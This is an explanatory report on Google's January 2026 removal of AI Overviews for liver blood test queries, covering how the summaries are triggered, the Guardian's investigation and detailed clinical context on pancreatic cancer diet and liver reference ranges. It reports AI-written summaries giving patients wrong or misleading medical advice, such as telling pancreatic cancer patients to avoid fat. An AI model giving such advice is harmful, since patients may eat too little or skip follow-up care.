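# Google's removal of AI Overviews from some medical searches in January 2026

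## What are AI Overviews, and when does Google show one?

An AI Overview is a summary, written by a language model, that Google places above or among ordinary web search results. On 11 January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google had stopped showing these summaries for two searches about normal liver test results. The newspaper had called such summaries dangerous in an earlier investigation. Google never confirmed the individual removals, so the evidence comes from people who ran the searches and noted what appeared. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how Google decides whether to show a summary.

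The feature began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment named Search Generative Experience. A year later, Google renamed it and launched it to users in the United States (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). By July 2025 Google was reporting more than 2 billion users. Most of them never chose it, because the summaries appear in the default search. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says users cannot turn the feature off. They can pick a "Web" filter after each search, which leaves only text links.

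### From query to summary

Google decides whether to show a summary for each query, the exact words a person types into the search box. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the summary must add something to the ordinary results, and Google must have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It also lists cases where Google tries to limit summaries, including highly sensitive or dangerous topics, breaking news, and odd searches for which the web has little good material. The list does not include health as such. For queries where bad information could do serious damage, which the search industry takes to include health queries, Google says it applies a higher standard to the sources behind a summary, and that many of these summaries include advice to consult an expert.

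Google says in *AI features and your website*, its guide for site owners, that AI Overviews "often don't trigger". It does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them by sending queries and counting how many bring up a summary. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. A year earlier, a Pew Research Center team found that summaries were more likely to appear for longer queries, queries that open with a question word and queries with both a noun and a verb. Both studies compared different queries, not rewordings of the same one, but if phrasing matters this much in general, a summary could plausibly disappear for one wording of a medical question and remain for another.

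*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a document that Google published in November 2026 about the next step, retrieval. Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then pass snippets from those pages to the model as source material. The model may also run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Google's current guide to generative search gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. The summary may therefore draw on several queries besides the one the person typed, and it may cite pages that are not in the results listed below it.

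A version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the summary from this material. Google calls this grounding, meaning that the retrieved pages are supposed to support what the model writes. Finally, Google adds links to the supporting pages as small icons, cards or a carousel. It chooses these links by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. The same document describes checks that Google runs before a response appears, so Google can presumably block a summary at the end of the process as well as at the start.

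The model behind AI Overviews has changed several times. In November 2025, Google began sending only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. In January 2026, the month of the liver test removals, Google made Gemini 3 the default for all AI Overviews, as it announced in *Just ask anything*. Comparing summaries from before and after that switch therefore also means comparing different models. By November 2026, Google was sending the hardest questions to a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Southern (2026), *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*.

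Deciding whether to show an AI Overview is a separate step from writing it, so Google can switch summaries off for a query without changing the model, the index or the source pages. When a summary disappears, an observer can conclude only that the query did not trigger one on that occasion. Google may not have corrected the text, and the model's answer might be no better if a slightly different query triggered a summary. Google also doesn't display a reason when a summary is missing. For seven queries, Xu and colleagues found a message in the hidden code of the results page stating that no AI Overview was available for the search, but this message was not visible on the screen.

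### Featured snippets and AI Mode

Two other Google features answer questions directly, and both matter for what people saw after the removals.

The featured snippet, the older of the two features, is an excerpt from a website that appears prominently at the top of the page (9to5Google, 2024). Its words come from one site, which a reader can open to see them in context. An AI Overview is new text that may draw on many pages. Even if every source is right about its own subject, the summary can drop a condition or combine facts that do not belong together. Snippets largely avoid this kind of error, though they can mislead if the page is wrong or the excerpt stops too early. Google claimed in 2024 that the two features were about equally accurate in its tests, but it gave no figures.

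AI Mode is a separate conversational search feature that lets people ask follow-up questions. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment and expected it to answer "far more queries" than AI Overviews did. The two features may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different text and links. According to a Google search engineer's remarks in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, AI Overviews sit on top of the old retrieval and ranking system, while AI Mode has its own newer infrastructure but also uses search.

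On a phone, a person can expand an AI Overview, type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode, which keeps the context of the first search. A person who gets no AI Overview can still put the same question to AI Mode, so Google can still give an AI-written answer after turning off the summary on the main results page.

### The precedent of May 2024

Google had previously restricted when AI Overviews appear. Within days of the US launch in May 2024, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One AI Overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, an idea from an old forum post. Another answered "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

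Liz Reid, then head of Search, responded on 30 May in a Google blog post, *AI Overviews*. Reid wrote that the summaries generally did not invent things, and that the errors came from misread queries, misread nuances of language, and a lack of good material on some subjects. Reid also complained of faked screenshots, including some about smoking in pregnancy and about depression, and said that content policy violations occurred in fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that brought up a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene content that broke Google's rules, which an ordinary factual mistake does not necessarily do.

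Google had by then made more than a dozen technical changes. Some reduced the use of satire in summaries, and of user-generated content where it could lead to misleading advice. Others changed when summaries appeared. Google added "triggering restrictions" for queries where summaries had not proved helpful. For health queries, where it said it already had strong guardrails, it had launched "additional triggering refinements to enhance our quality protections". In the post, Google did not name the affected health queries or say how many there were.

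Reid also wrote that Google works on updates that help broad sets of queries, rather than only fixing queries one by one. She mentioned in the same post that Google had established processes for removing individual responses that break policy, so both methods existed long before January 2026.

Google's retreat on health seems to have been short. On 25 June 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews* reported that summaries had returned to many health searches since the previous weekend, though not to more serious ones, such as those about heart attacks and cancers. The report was based on one writer's own searches, prompted by similar remarks from others in the trade, and nobody had yet done a systematic count. Google later announced an expansion to "thousands more health topics", as BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google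 Search* reported, but did not make clear which ones.

### What people do when a summary appears

An error in an AI Overview can reach more people than one in the tenth search result because the overview appears where users look first, usually above every ordinary link. *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries* (Schoon, 2026) describes a larger format that was in wide use by the end of August 2026. On a phone, the cited sources may be hidden until the user taps "Show more". The harm a wrong summary can do depends a good deal on whether people read past it.

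The Pew team has the best record of what people did. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 distinct Google queries in March 2025. The researchers reloaded the result pages on 10 and 11 April to see which ones carried an AI Overview, then looked at what each person had done after each search.

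| Next action after a results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | n/a |

About 18% of the searches produced a summary. The differences in clicking and in ending the session remained in a regression that controlled for the form of the query and each person's habits. The link between summaries and ending the session varied with the form of the query, which matters for medical questions. A summary was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of ending the session for a plain keyword query, but about 1.2 times for a query that opened with a question word, because people who ask questions tend to end their sessions sooner anyway.

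The study is observational, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. They checked for summaries between ten days and six weeks after the original searches, so they probably put some pages in the wrong group. "Ending the session" meant leaving the browser for five seconds or more, which users might do because they were satisfied or because they were interrupted. The searches also covered every subject, not just health. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, provides firmer evidence about causation. It found that summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%, and that users were no more satisfied. The summaries therefore do seem to keep people from opening other pages.

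In 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans about AI answers to health searches. Of those who look up symptoms online, 65% had seen such answers. The survey found that 55% considered them somewhat reliable and 8% very reliable. These figures show moderate trust, but not whether people who trust the answers also check a second page.

A small interview study suggests that people look beyond AI Overviews when they search for health information. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) asked 27 people in the summer and fall of 2024 to think aloud as they searched. Each person looked up whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and then a health question from their own life. About a third commented on the AI Overviews, mostly with doubt, and five said they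 skipped them. No participant reported stopping at the summary. One person, looking up an unusual urine test result in a search much like the liver queries, said the overview covered the basics but scrolled past it, remembering the advice about eating rocks.

These interviews are hard to reconcile with the click data, which deserve more weight as evidence of ordinary behaviour. The interviewers recruited through loose acquaintances, and about three quarters of the participants had a university degree. The feature was only months old, and jokes about it were recent. Most importantly, a researcher sat with the participants and had asked them to investigate a question, and few people in that position would stop after one paragraph. The Pew panel searched without a researcher present and opened a cited source on one visit in a hundred. Neither study observed someone alone at home looking up a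 blood test result.

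## What did the Guardian's first investigation find?

The Guardian published its investigation on 2 January 2026, nine days before it reported the removals. Minh Nga's *Google AI accused of giving incorrect medical advice that could be fatal* (2026) and the website Patient Safety Learning both give that date. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, the newspaper ran a range of health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Several of them found misleading or incorrect guidance. Google disputed the findings and said many of the examples were incomplete screenshots.

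According to other outlets, the investigation found errors on four subjects: diet for people with pancreatic cancer, tests for vaginal cancer, mental health, and liver blood tests. The liver summaries listed normal results with little context. *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that Pamela Healy, chief executive of the British Liver Trust, called these summaries "alarming" because people with serious liver disease might think they were well and skip a follow-up appointment.

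Charities had already complained about most of this. In March 2025, 70 health organisations met online to discuss AI Overviews, and some then contributed to *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report by the Patient Information Forum, a UK membership body for people who work in health information. In its appendix, 11 organisations gave examples of bad results. Pancreatic Cancer UK objected to a summary that told patients to avoid high-fat foods. The mental health charity Mind objected to results on psychosis and eating disorders. The British Liver Trust's entry concerned the query "What is the normal range for liver blood tests", one of the two queries whose summaries Google later removed. Of the Guardian's examples, only the one about vaginal cancer has no counterpart in the appendix.

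The forum's website linked to this report in 2025, so the report came before the investigation. The overlap suggests the Guardian started at least partly from errors the charities knew about. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* also describes the investigation as following concerns from health groups and professionals. If the reporters then got the same errors from new searches, those errors had lasted for months.

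### High-fat food and pancreatic cancer

The summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. Anna Jewell, director of support, research and influencing at Pancreatic Cancer UK, called this "completely incorrect". She said a patient who followed it might not get enough calories, might struggle to gain weight, and might then be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, says the advice "isn't wrong but lacks crucial context", since it could lead patients to eat too little during treatment.

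The case for EMARKETER's view starts with the pancreas, which makes enzymes that break down food, including fat. A tumour can block the duct that carries these enzymes to the gut. About three in four patients with advanced pancreatic cancer have too little enzyme activity to digest food normally, according to *Pancreatic exocrine insufficiency* (de la Iglesia, Vujasinovic and colleagues, 2026). Undigested fat can cause bloating, oily stools and weight loss, so eating less fat seems sensible. The American Institute for Cancer Research, in an article based on advice from a specialist dietitian, says some people with the disease need to avoid excess fat for this reason.

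Current clinical guidance instead has patients take the missing enzymes as capsules with their food, in doses that depend on the meal. A panel of 17 US specialists recommended starting with at least 48,000 to 72,000 units per meal of lipase, the enzyme that digests fat, and taking more with fattier meals (Gallagher, Yaceczko and colleagues, 2026, *Pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy in pancreatic cancer*). Cancer Council Victoria in Australia likewise tells patients that they may need slightly more with foods such as pizza. De la Iglesia and colleagues consider fat restriction generally unnecessary for patients on an adequate dose, and they warn that strict diets may be counterproductive for people who are already malnourished. They note that people who cut down on fat may have no symptoms, which could make the enzyme shortage harder to spot.

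Advice written for patients is blunter. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?*, updated in May 2026, states that there are no foods to avoid because of the disease. It tells people who have lost weight to avoid low-fat products and to cook with full-fat milk, butter or ghee. Before the investigation, the charity had already written in its entry in the Patient Information Forum's 2025 report that many patients need high-fat foods to gain or maintain weight. *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a leaflet from the British hospice Dorothy House, answers the question of whether to follow a low-fat diet with a capitalised "NO". Its suggested snacks include cake, cheese and crisps.

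More than 80% of people with the most common form of pancreatic cancer are malnourished at diagnosis, according to the *Report from the 21st Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*. Gallagher and colleagues write that chemotherapy becomes harder to tolerate as nutrition worsens. Fat is dense in calories, and patients who give it up have to replace those calories with other food, often despite a poor appetite.

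"Completely incorrect" is the better description of the summary, because "avoid high-fat foods" contradicts current guidance as a general rule for people with pancreatic cancer. EMARKETER's description fits a narrower group: patients who get too few enzymes and feel ill after a fatty meal. That group may be large, because treatment is often poor. De la Iglesia and colleagues cite a US study in which only 21.9% of pancreatic cancer patients filled a prescription for enzymes and 5.5% received an adequate dose. But even for this group, the recommended remedy is enough enzymes. Adding the missing context to the summary would mean telling most readers to do something other than avoid fat.

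Slashdot, like the charities' 2025 report before it, slightly overstated the problem when it described the summary's advice as the exact opposite of what patients should hear. That description is true for people who need to regain weight, but patients whose weight is steady can eat what they normally eat, according to Pancreatic Cancer UK's current advice.

The low-fat advice may have come from guidance on a different disease, chronic pancreatitis, which is a long-lasting inflammation of the pancreas. The *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for chronic pancreatitis 2021* recommend a short-term diet of 30 to 35 grams of fat a day for some patients with abdominal or back pain. Once the pancreas no longer makes enough enzymes, the guidelines recommend 40 to 70 grams a day along with enzyme capsules, and warn against restricting fat too much. A language model that mixed up the two diseases,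 or the two stages, could have written the summary that the Guardian saw. This is a guess, and testing it would require the pages the summary cited.

### The Pap test and vaginal cancer

For the query "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests", the AI Overview listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A Pap test, or cervical smear, screens for cervical cancer. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the cancer charity the Eve Appeal, called the summary "completely wrong information". TechSpot reported that experts worried such answers could lead people to dismiss serious symptoms. For example, a woman with unusual bleeding might decide not to see a doctor because her last smear was clear.

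There is less evidence for this example than for the pancreatic one. It consists of one charity's judgement and a short description of the summary, and the retellings do not compare either with clinical guidance on diagnosing vaginal cancer. It is also unclear from them how the summary presented the test. Presenting a smear as the way to find the disease would be a worse mistake than listing it among several things a doctor might do during an examination, and would create more of the danger that Lamnisos and the other experts described.

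### Psychosis and eating disorders

Stephen Buckley, head of information at Mind, said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice" and that some could lead people to avoid seeking help. The retellings quote these judgements but not the queries or the summaries. Mind's entry in the charities' 2025 report is more specific, though its examples may not be the ones Buckley reviewed for the Guardian.

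Some of Mind's complaints in that entry concerned plain errors. The summary for "manic episode" stated that mania lasts a week, which is actually the minimum for an episode to count as mania. Mind feared that the mistake could put people off seeking help. Another summary recommended eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days, which Mind considered dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. For "hearing voices" and "psychosis", Mind found the information broadly correct but objected to where the summaries sent people. One recommended a service only for young people and linked to a different organisation.

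Mind says that people with psychosis commonly search for "I'm being spied on", and that the summary might encourage a delusion by focusing on how to identify the spy and on taking the threat seriously. The same advice could be useful to someone whose partner has put a tracker on their phone. As far as the outside reviewers could see, Google has only the words of the query to go on, so an accurate summary could still harm some of the people who read it. An accuracy check against medical sources would probably miss this harm unless the reviewer knew which people tend to search for those words.

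### What the examples can support

The investigation showed that Google's AI Overviews gave bad medical advice on several subjects to people who had typed ordinary questions. The pancreatic example alone is enough to show that bad advice appeared, but the investigation cannot establish how often. To estimate an error rate, researchers would have to choose a set of queries without seeing the answers, then count the wrong summaries. The Guardian published a selection of examples, and reporters looking for bad summaries could have found a handful whether one in five was wrong or one in a thousand. Google's statement that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are factual and helpful is therefore compatible with the newspaper's findings. With more than 2 billion users, Google could be right and still be giving dangerous answers to many people.

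The investigation also did not measure whether AI Overviews were worse than the ordinary results below them. Someone who skipped the summary and opened the American Institute for Cancer Research page would still have read advice to avoid excess fat, but the page limited that advice to some patients and explained why.

Each organisation reviewed material in its own field, so the reviewers were well placed to spot errors. They also had an interest in the outcome. Half of the organisations at the March 2025 meeting reported a fall in web traffic, and 70% of those blamed AI Overviews. This interest may have affected how strongly the reviewers worded their criticism, but it matters little for the pancreatic example, because clinicians in several countries give advice that supports the charity's main point.

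A later survey by the Patient Information Forum has similar limits. *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* covers 62 organisations that responded between August and October 2025. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies about their own subject in AI overviews, but an organisation that had seen one bad summary all year would count the same as one that saw them every day.

Individual examples were also difficult to check. The Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, drawing on different sources, Search Engine Journal reported. In 2025, the charities had complained that it was "virtually impossible" to get the same answer twice. Getting a sensible answer from a repeated search therefore does not show that an earlier screenshot was fake or unusual, or that Google has fixed the problem.

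Summaries can also change because the web has changed. The MS Society, a charity for people with multiple sclerosis, found by chance an AI Overview that treated two separate forms of the disease as if one followed the other. The charity published a web page answering that question, and the summary became correct. The 2025 report expressed doubt that charities could keep correcting Google's summaries this way.

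None of the outlets identified a patient harmed by a summary. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the harm as "realized and ongoing". The explanation for this classification, which an AI system wrote, cites experts who warned of what could happen. In the forum's survey, which comes closer to showing actual effects, nearly one in ten organisations (about six) said they had evidence of users affected by misinformation from AI Overviews, but the published results do not describe those cases. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that such harm is generally hard to find because it leaves no record outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that nobody was hurt.

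## Why can a list of normal liver test values mislead a patient?

A person who searches for the normal range for liver blood tests probably has results to compare with it. Liver function tests (LFTs) are a group of measurements from one blood sample. Each measurement has its own normal range, and an unusual value means something different for each one.

### What the tests measure

*Guidelines on the management of abnormal liver blood tests* (Newsome, Cramb and colleagues, 2017) recommends that doctors start with five of the six tests below and add AST later if needed. The British Society of Gastroenterology commissioned the guideline, which was still current when the Guardian ran its searches.

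| Test | What it is | What an unusual result can suggest | Reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALT | Enzyme found mostly in liver cells | High: injured or dying liver cells | Damage |
| AST | Enzyme in liver cells, the heart and other muscle | High: liver injury, but also a heart attack or inflamed muscle | Damage |
| ALP | Enzyme from the bile ducts and from bone | High: blocked or diseased bile ducts, bone disease, pregnancy, a growing child | Damage |
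| GGT | Enzyme in the liver, kidney and gut, but not bone | High: obesity, alcohol, some medicines, bile duct disease | Damage |
| Bilirubin | Pigment from old red blood cells, which the liver clears | High: liver disease, a blocked bile duct, or a harmless inherited condition called Gilbert's syndrome | Function |
| Albumin | Protein that only the liver makes | Low: a failing liver, but also severe infection, kidney disease or poor absorption of food | Function |

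Injured cells release their enzymes into the blood, so a high enzyme reading suggests current damage. Bilirubin and albumin reflect how well the liver is working. Newsome and colleagues avoid the name "liver function tests" because most abnormal results are raised enzymes. The American College of Gastroenterology also prefers "liver chemistries" or "liver tests" in its *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2017). The old name can also mislead patients, since "liver function: normal" sounds as if the whole liver is healthy.

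Doctors read the tests together, so someone who only checks each number against its own range misses what the combinations show. A high ALP could come from bone or the liver, and a high GGT alongside it points to the liver. The ratio of AST to ALT can be a sign of scarring even when both values are normal.

### How a laboratory decides what is normal

Researchers usually set a reference range by testing a group of healthy people and excluding the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of results. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside the range by design, and the chance of an outlying result grows with the number of tests. If five tests were independent, a healthy person would have a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of being inside all five ranges and about a 23% chance of having at least one "abnormal" result.

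The true share is probably lower because the tests are not independent, and ALT and AST tend to rise together. The calculated share also falls to about 12% (1 − 0.975⁵) if only results in the worrying direction count, meaning high enzymes, high bilirubin or low albumin. Abnormal results are more common among actual patients because many have a reason for the test. Newsome and colleagues report that GPs requested 130,849 liver panels from a Birmingham hospital trust in 2016, and that 30% contained at least one result outside the range. They also cite a Scottish study in which only 3.9% of people with an abnormal ALT or AST were diagnosed with significant liver disease within five years. A list of ranges alone can therefore frighten healthy people as well as reassure sick ones.

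The limits also depend heavily on who counts as healthy. In *Updated Reference Limits for Liver Blood Tests*, Åberg, Jula and colleagues (2025) began with 5,412 Finnish adults. They removed people with signs of fatty liver or scarring, people who developed liver disease in the next ten years, and then those with risk factors such as diabetes, excess weight or hazardous drinking. Excluding people with certain other illnesses or medicines left 396. The upper ALT limit fell from 50 to 35 units per litre (U/L) for women and from 84 to 57 for men, while the median for women fell only from 17 to 14. Only 226 women in the final group had an ALT result, so the five or six highest readings largely determined their limit.

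Åberg and colleagues compared their ALT limits with those from earlier research, including the following:

| Reference group | Upper limit, men (U/L) | Upper limit, women (U/L) | Share of healthy results below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean potential liver donors with healthy biopsies, 2010 | 35 | 26 | 97.5% |
| Blood donors without liver risk factors, 2021 | 42 | 30 | 95% |
| Finnish adults after strict exclusions, 2025 | 57 | 35 | 97.5% |
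| The same Finnish adults, with a lower cut-off | 41 | 27 | 95% |
| International group selected by a doctor's interview, 2010 | 59 | 41 | 97.5% |
| Nordic volunteers who considered themselves healthy, 2004 | 70 | 45 | 97.5% |

The lowest limits in the comparison, 30 for men and 19 for women, came from a 2002 study that excluded high ALT values before calculating its upper limits. Åberg and colleagues also attribute the low limits to the study's laboratory method, which lacked a form of vitamin B6 that the ALT enzyme needs.

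Men have higher ALT limits than women in every row. Age matters more for some tests than for others. The Nordic researchers set the upper GGT limit at 45 for women under 40 and at 75 for women 40 and older. ALP is naturally higher in growing children. The evidence on nationality and ethnicity is weaker. The Korean limits are low, but that could be partly because the donors were 29 years old on average. The international study found that GGT varied by region but found no meaningful regional variation in the other liver tests it covered.

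Laboratories differ in which of these limits they use. The hospital laboratory in *Borderline liver enzyme patterns and their metabolic–inflammatory signatures* counts a woman's ALT as high if it is above 25. In *Diagnostic Usefulness of SP-D, CCL2/MCP-1, and IL-18 in Assessing Respiratory Function*, a study of COVID-19 patients, the normal range for women goes up to 33. Some laboratories still use the test manufacturer's older limits, sometimes with the same number for both sexes, according to *Determining Upper Limit of Alanine Aminotransferase in Iranian Cohort Population*.

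### One woman with an ALT of 38

If a woman's ALT is 38 U/L, her result is normal by a general upper limit of 40. The European liver association and most Asia-Pacific guidelines still use that limit for hepatitis B, according to *Heterogeneity Analysis of HBeAg-Positive Chronic Hepatitis B Patients with Ultra-High Viral Load*. But the hepatitis B guideline from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD, 2025) defines normal as under 25 for women and under 35 for men. By that standard, her result is about one and a half times the limit.

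The lower cutoff also applies to people without hepatitis B. *New guidelines for abnormal liver values released* (Basilio, 2017) reports that the American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guideline set the healthy upper limit at 19 to 25 for women and 29 to 33 for men, and recommended further assessment for anyone above it.

The choice of limit could change how a doctor classifies her. If she has chronic hepatitis B with little virus in her blood and no e-antigen (a viral protein that doctors use to stage the infection), her infection would be inactive under AASLD's definitions as long as her ALT was normal. Her ALT of 38 is above AASLD's limit, so she falls into what AASLD calls the "grey zone". If the same definitions used a limit of 40, her infection would be classified as inactive.

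Specialists disagree about which limit is better. The American College of Gastroenterology chose low limits because people in the United States, Europe and Asia whose results exceed them die of liver disease more often, according to Newswise's *ACG guideline on evaluation of abnormal liver chemistries recommends new normal*. Newsome and colleagues suspect that many current limits are too high, because the "healthy" groups used to set them included people with undetected fatty liver disease.

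Åberg and colleagues argue for somewhat higher limits, and they checked theirs against 20,423 other Finns. Among people whose ALT was above the limit but no more than one and a half times it, as this woman's would be, 1.4% had a serious liver event such as cirrhosis or liver cancer within ten years, compared with 0.3% of those in range. The absolute risk is small despite the large relative difference. Lower limits would send many more healthy people for tests they do not need. The dispute is mostly about how many false alarms to accept to find one more person with disease, and a search summary that gives a single upper limit leaves that dispute out.

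Her age can matter even if the ALT limit stays the same. In November 2026, new British guidelines recommended checking people with type 2 diabetes for advanced liver disease, as Liver UK's *New liver disease guidelines* (2026) explains. (Liver UK is the current name of the British Liver Trust.) The check for scarring starts with a score called FIB-4:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT)

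Suppose this woman has diabetes, with an AST of 36 and a platelet count of 200 billion per litre. Neither number would stand out on many laboratory reports. Her FIB-4 score would be about 1.7 at age 58, but about 1.0 at age 35 with the same blood results. Doctors commonly look further at 1.3 or above, the threshold in *Tips for Hepatologist Referral of Patients with Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*. A score of 1.7 would normally lead to another blood test or a scan of liver stiffness. It is not a diagnosis, and Åberg and colleagues describe the accuracy of FIB-4 as modest. But it gives the 58-year-old a reason to go back to her doctor, which she could not find by checking each number against a list.

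### Serious disease with normal results

People with badly scarred livers often have normal enzymes, a more basic problem that better limits would not fix. Åberg and colleagues cite a review in which 72% to 88% of people with advanced fibrosis (scarring) in primary care had a normal ALT. So did 91% of people with no symptoms and compensated cirrhosis, which is severe scarring in a liver that still works well enough.

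The liver enzyme ALT can be normal in a scarred liver because it reflects cell injury around the time of the test, whereas scars build up over years. Viral and autoimmune hepatitis often inflame liver cells and raise enzyme levels. In fatty liver disease and alcohol-related disease, cells tend to die in a more orderly way, and enzyme levels may stay normal while scar tissue spreads. Tests of liver function can also stay normal for a long time because the liver has a lot of spare capacity. Blood clotting, which depends on proteins made by the liver, usually suffers only after the liver has lost more than 70% of its ability to make them.

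As an extreme example, Newsome and colleagues write that a patient taking a statin for cholesterol may have an ALT of 80 and be well, while a patient with end-stage alcohol-related liver disease may have an ALT of 30 and only weeks to live.

Biopsy studies show that lowering the limit does not solve this. In *Identifying MASLD Patients with MASH or Significant Fibrosis*, 130 patients with fatty liver disease had an ALT below the conventional limits of 50 for men and 40 for women, and half of them had significant scarring. *Clinical and histopathological features of chronic hepatitis B* used stricter limits of 30 and 19. Of the 202 hepatitis B patients below those limits, 129 (64%) had significant inflammation or scarring, compared with 72% of those above them. Both studies examined liver tissue from people with a known liver disease, so these percentages would be far too high for the general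 public.

Even so, most people with normal results are not ill. In the Finnish follow-up, 18,049 people had an ALT in range, and 68 of them later had a serious liver event. Those 68 made up most of the 104 people who had such an event, though some may have developed the disease only after the test. A normal ALT is good news for an average person, mainly because their risk is low to begin with.

A normal result is much weaker evidence of a healthy liver in someone who drinks heavily or has diabetes or hepatitis. In *Direct targeting of risk factors significantly increases the detection of liver cirrhosis*, 26% of the at-risk people scanned had raised liver stiffness, compared with 7% in an earlier French study of people over 45 without symptoms. Someone who looks up liver ranges because a doctor ordered the tests is probably closer to the at-risk group than the average adult is.

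The British Liver Trust's medical objection concerns people with liver disease, many of whom have no symptoms until a late stage, which is why testing matters (British Liver Trust, 2026). Healy's warning about skipped appointments describes false reassurance, in which a person with a disease wrongly concludes that they are well. This can happen if the summary's limit is too high for the reader, so that an abnormal result looks normal. It can also happen if the result is normal but the reader does not know how little a normal result rules out.

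Missed follow-up is a known problem in liver disease. Newsome and colleagues report that more than half of patients who arrived with end-stage disease and no earlier diagnosis already had abnormal liver tests in their records. Liver UK describes the case of Stephen, a man with type 2 diabetes whose liver tests were abnormal in 2014, but whose doctors did not refer him for further assessment. He learned in 2024 that he had cirrhosis, and died within four months, aged 62. A patient who skips an appointment after reading a Google summary could lose the same chance of early treatment, although Google had no part in Stephen's case.

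### Three different faults

According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the Guardian described the liver summaries as "masses of numbers, little context" and found that they did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent gave the same account of the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* added that the summaries did not explain the role of medicines or existing illnesses. These articles do not reproduce the numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly what was wrong. There are three possibilities, each needing a different correction.

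The summary could have contained a wrong number, such as an upper ALT limit of 80 for women, which none of the guidelines or studies above would support. Healy came close to alleging this when she said that the ranges in the summaries "can vary drastically from what is actually considered normal". Outsiders cannot check this without the summary's text. Published upper limits for women run from 19 to 45, so almost any figure in that span has some respectable source. Google's later statement that much of the information was "not inaccurate" addresses only the charge that the numbers were wrong.

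A correct limit can also mislead a patient if it was set for a different group. A careful study of healthy Finnish men found an upper limit of 57, but a woman who applied it to herself could be reassured by an ALT more than twice AASLD's limit for women. The reported summaries had this fault if they gave one range for everyone. Of the omissions the Guardian listed, sex is the most serious for ALT. Separate figures for men and women would help, but it would be safer to tell readers to use the range printed by the laboratory that ran their test.

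Finally, a list that gives the right range can still mislead a patient if it doesn't warn that someone with serious liver disease can have normal results. A woman with cirrhosis and an ALT of 20, for example, is within AASLD's limit. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust said the summaries lacked this warning, according to eWeek's *Google Scales Back AI Search Summaries Following Health Risk Backlash* (2026). She also objected to the bold type, which made it easy to miss that the numbers might not apply to the reader.

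The missing warning is probably the most dangerous of these faults, because correcting every number and sorting them all by age and sex would not fix it. It would also be the easiest to fix, because Google would only need to add that normal results do not rule out liver disease and that patients should keep their follow-up appointment whatever their results.

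## Which searches lost their summaries, and which kept them?

At least four news outlets typed liver test queries into Google in January 2026 and reported the results. The Guardian's report of Sunday 11 January covered four queries. Two of them no longer triggered an AI Overview: "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Two shorter phrasings, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still triggered one.

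Several hours after the Guardian published, the US technology site TechCrunch tried the two variants and got no AI Overview for either, according to TechBriefly. Google still offered to take the question to AI Mode. In "multiple cases" the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal. That phrase suggests more than two searches, so TechCrunch probably ran the two "normal range" queries as well.

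Gizmodo reported that on the morning of 13 January, both "normal range" queries returned short excerpts from ordinary search results instead of a summary. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* reported that the site's UK editor-in-chief also got no summary for the liver blood tests query.

| Query | Tester | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | The Guardian | Reported on 11 January | No AI Overview |
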